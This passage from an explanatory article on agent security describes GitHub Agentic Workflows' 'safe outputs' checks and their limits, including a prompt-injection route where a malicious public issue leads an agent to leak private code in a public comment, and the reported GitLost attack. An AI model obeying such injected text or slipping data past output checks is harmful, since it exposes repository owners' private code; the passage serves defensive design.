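Replacing the shell with typed tools may also restrict an agent less than it seems to. An agent that can only edit files and run the tests can still write any program into a test file and then run it. A developer could remove the action that runs the tests, but then the agent couldn't check its own work.

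### A shell that can only propose changes

Agentic Workflows, GitHub's system for running agents in automated jobs, keeps the shell and uses structured actions only for changes to GitHub. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that coding agents need "broad access to compilers, interpreters, scripts, and repository state". The agent therefore runs commands in a container behind the Squid firewall described earlier. Separate containers hold the credentials for GitHub and the language model.

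The agent can read from GitHub but has no permission to write. To post a comment or open a pull request, it calls a tool that records the proposal, which GitHub calls a safe output. After the agent has finished, separate code processes the proposals:

1. It discards any type of change that the workflow's author hasn't allowed.
2. It enforces limits on number, such as three pull requests per run.
3. It checks the content for secrets and unwanted material, and can remove URLs.
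4. It passes on only the proposals that survive every check.

A workflow's author sets this up in a few lines. An example in GitHub's documentation gives the agent read access to a repository's contents and lists two safe outputs: creating an issue and adding a comment. The agent can't add a third type during the run. The setup requires one extra job.

In the Codex example, the firewall would block the upload, but the attacker could instead ask the agent to put the commit in a comment on the public issue. If the workflow allows comments, the proposal would pass the first two checks. The content check might find an access key, but it would miss ordinary source code, which has no pattern for it to recognise. A person who reviewed the comment before publication could stop it, but the review would add a delay.

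In July 2026, Noma Security disclosed an attack of this kind, called GitLost. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* reports that a malicious public issue steered an agent that could read other repositories, including private ones, and post a public comment. The attack resembles the previous year's GitHub MCP case, even though the agent had no write credentials and separate code published its comment.

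According to GitHub, an agent can read other repositories only if the workflow's owner supplies a token that permits it. The owner can prevent this attack by not supplying the token or by limiting it to public repositories. If a job has to read private code, the owner can send its results to a private repository instead of a public issue.

GitHub announced plans in March 2026 to add rules based on whether a repository is public or private and on the role of the person who wrote the text. With such a rule, separate code could block any agent that had read a private repository from posting a public comment, even if the comment contained no recognisable secret. FIDES's list of permitted readers works on the same principle, but a repository-wide rule needs only one label, which GitHub already has.
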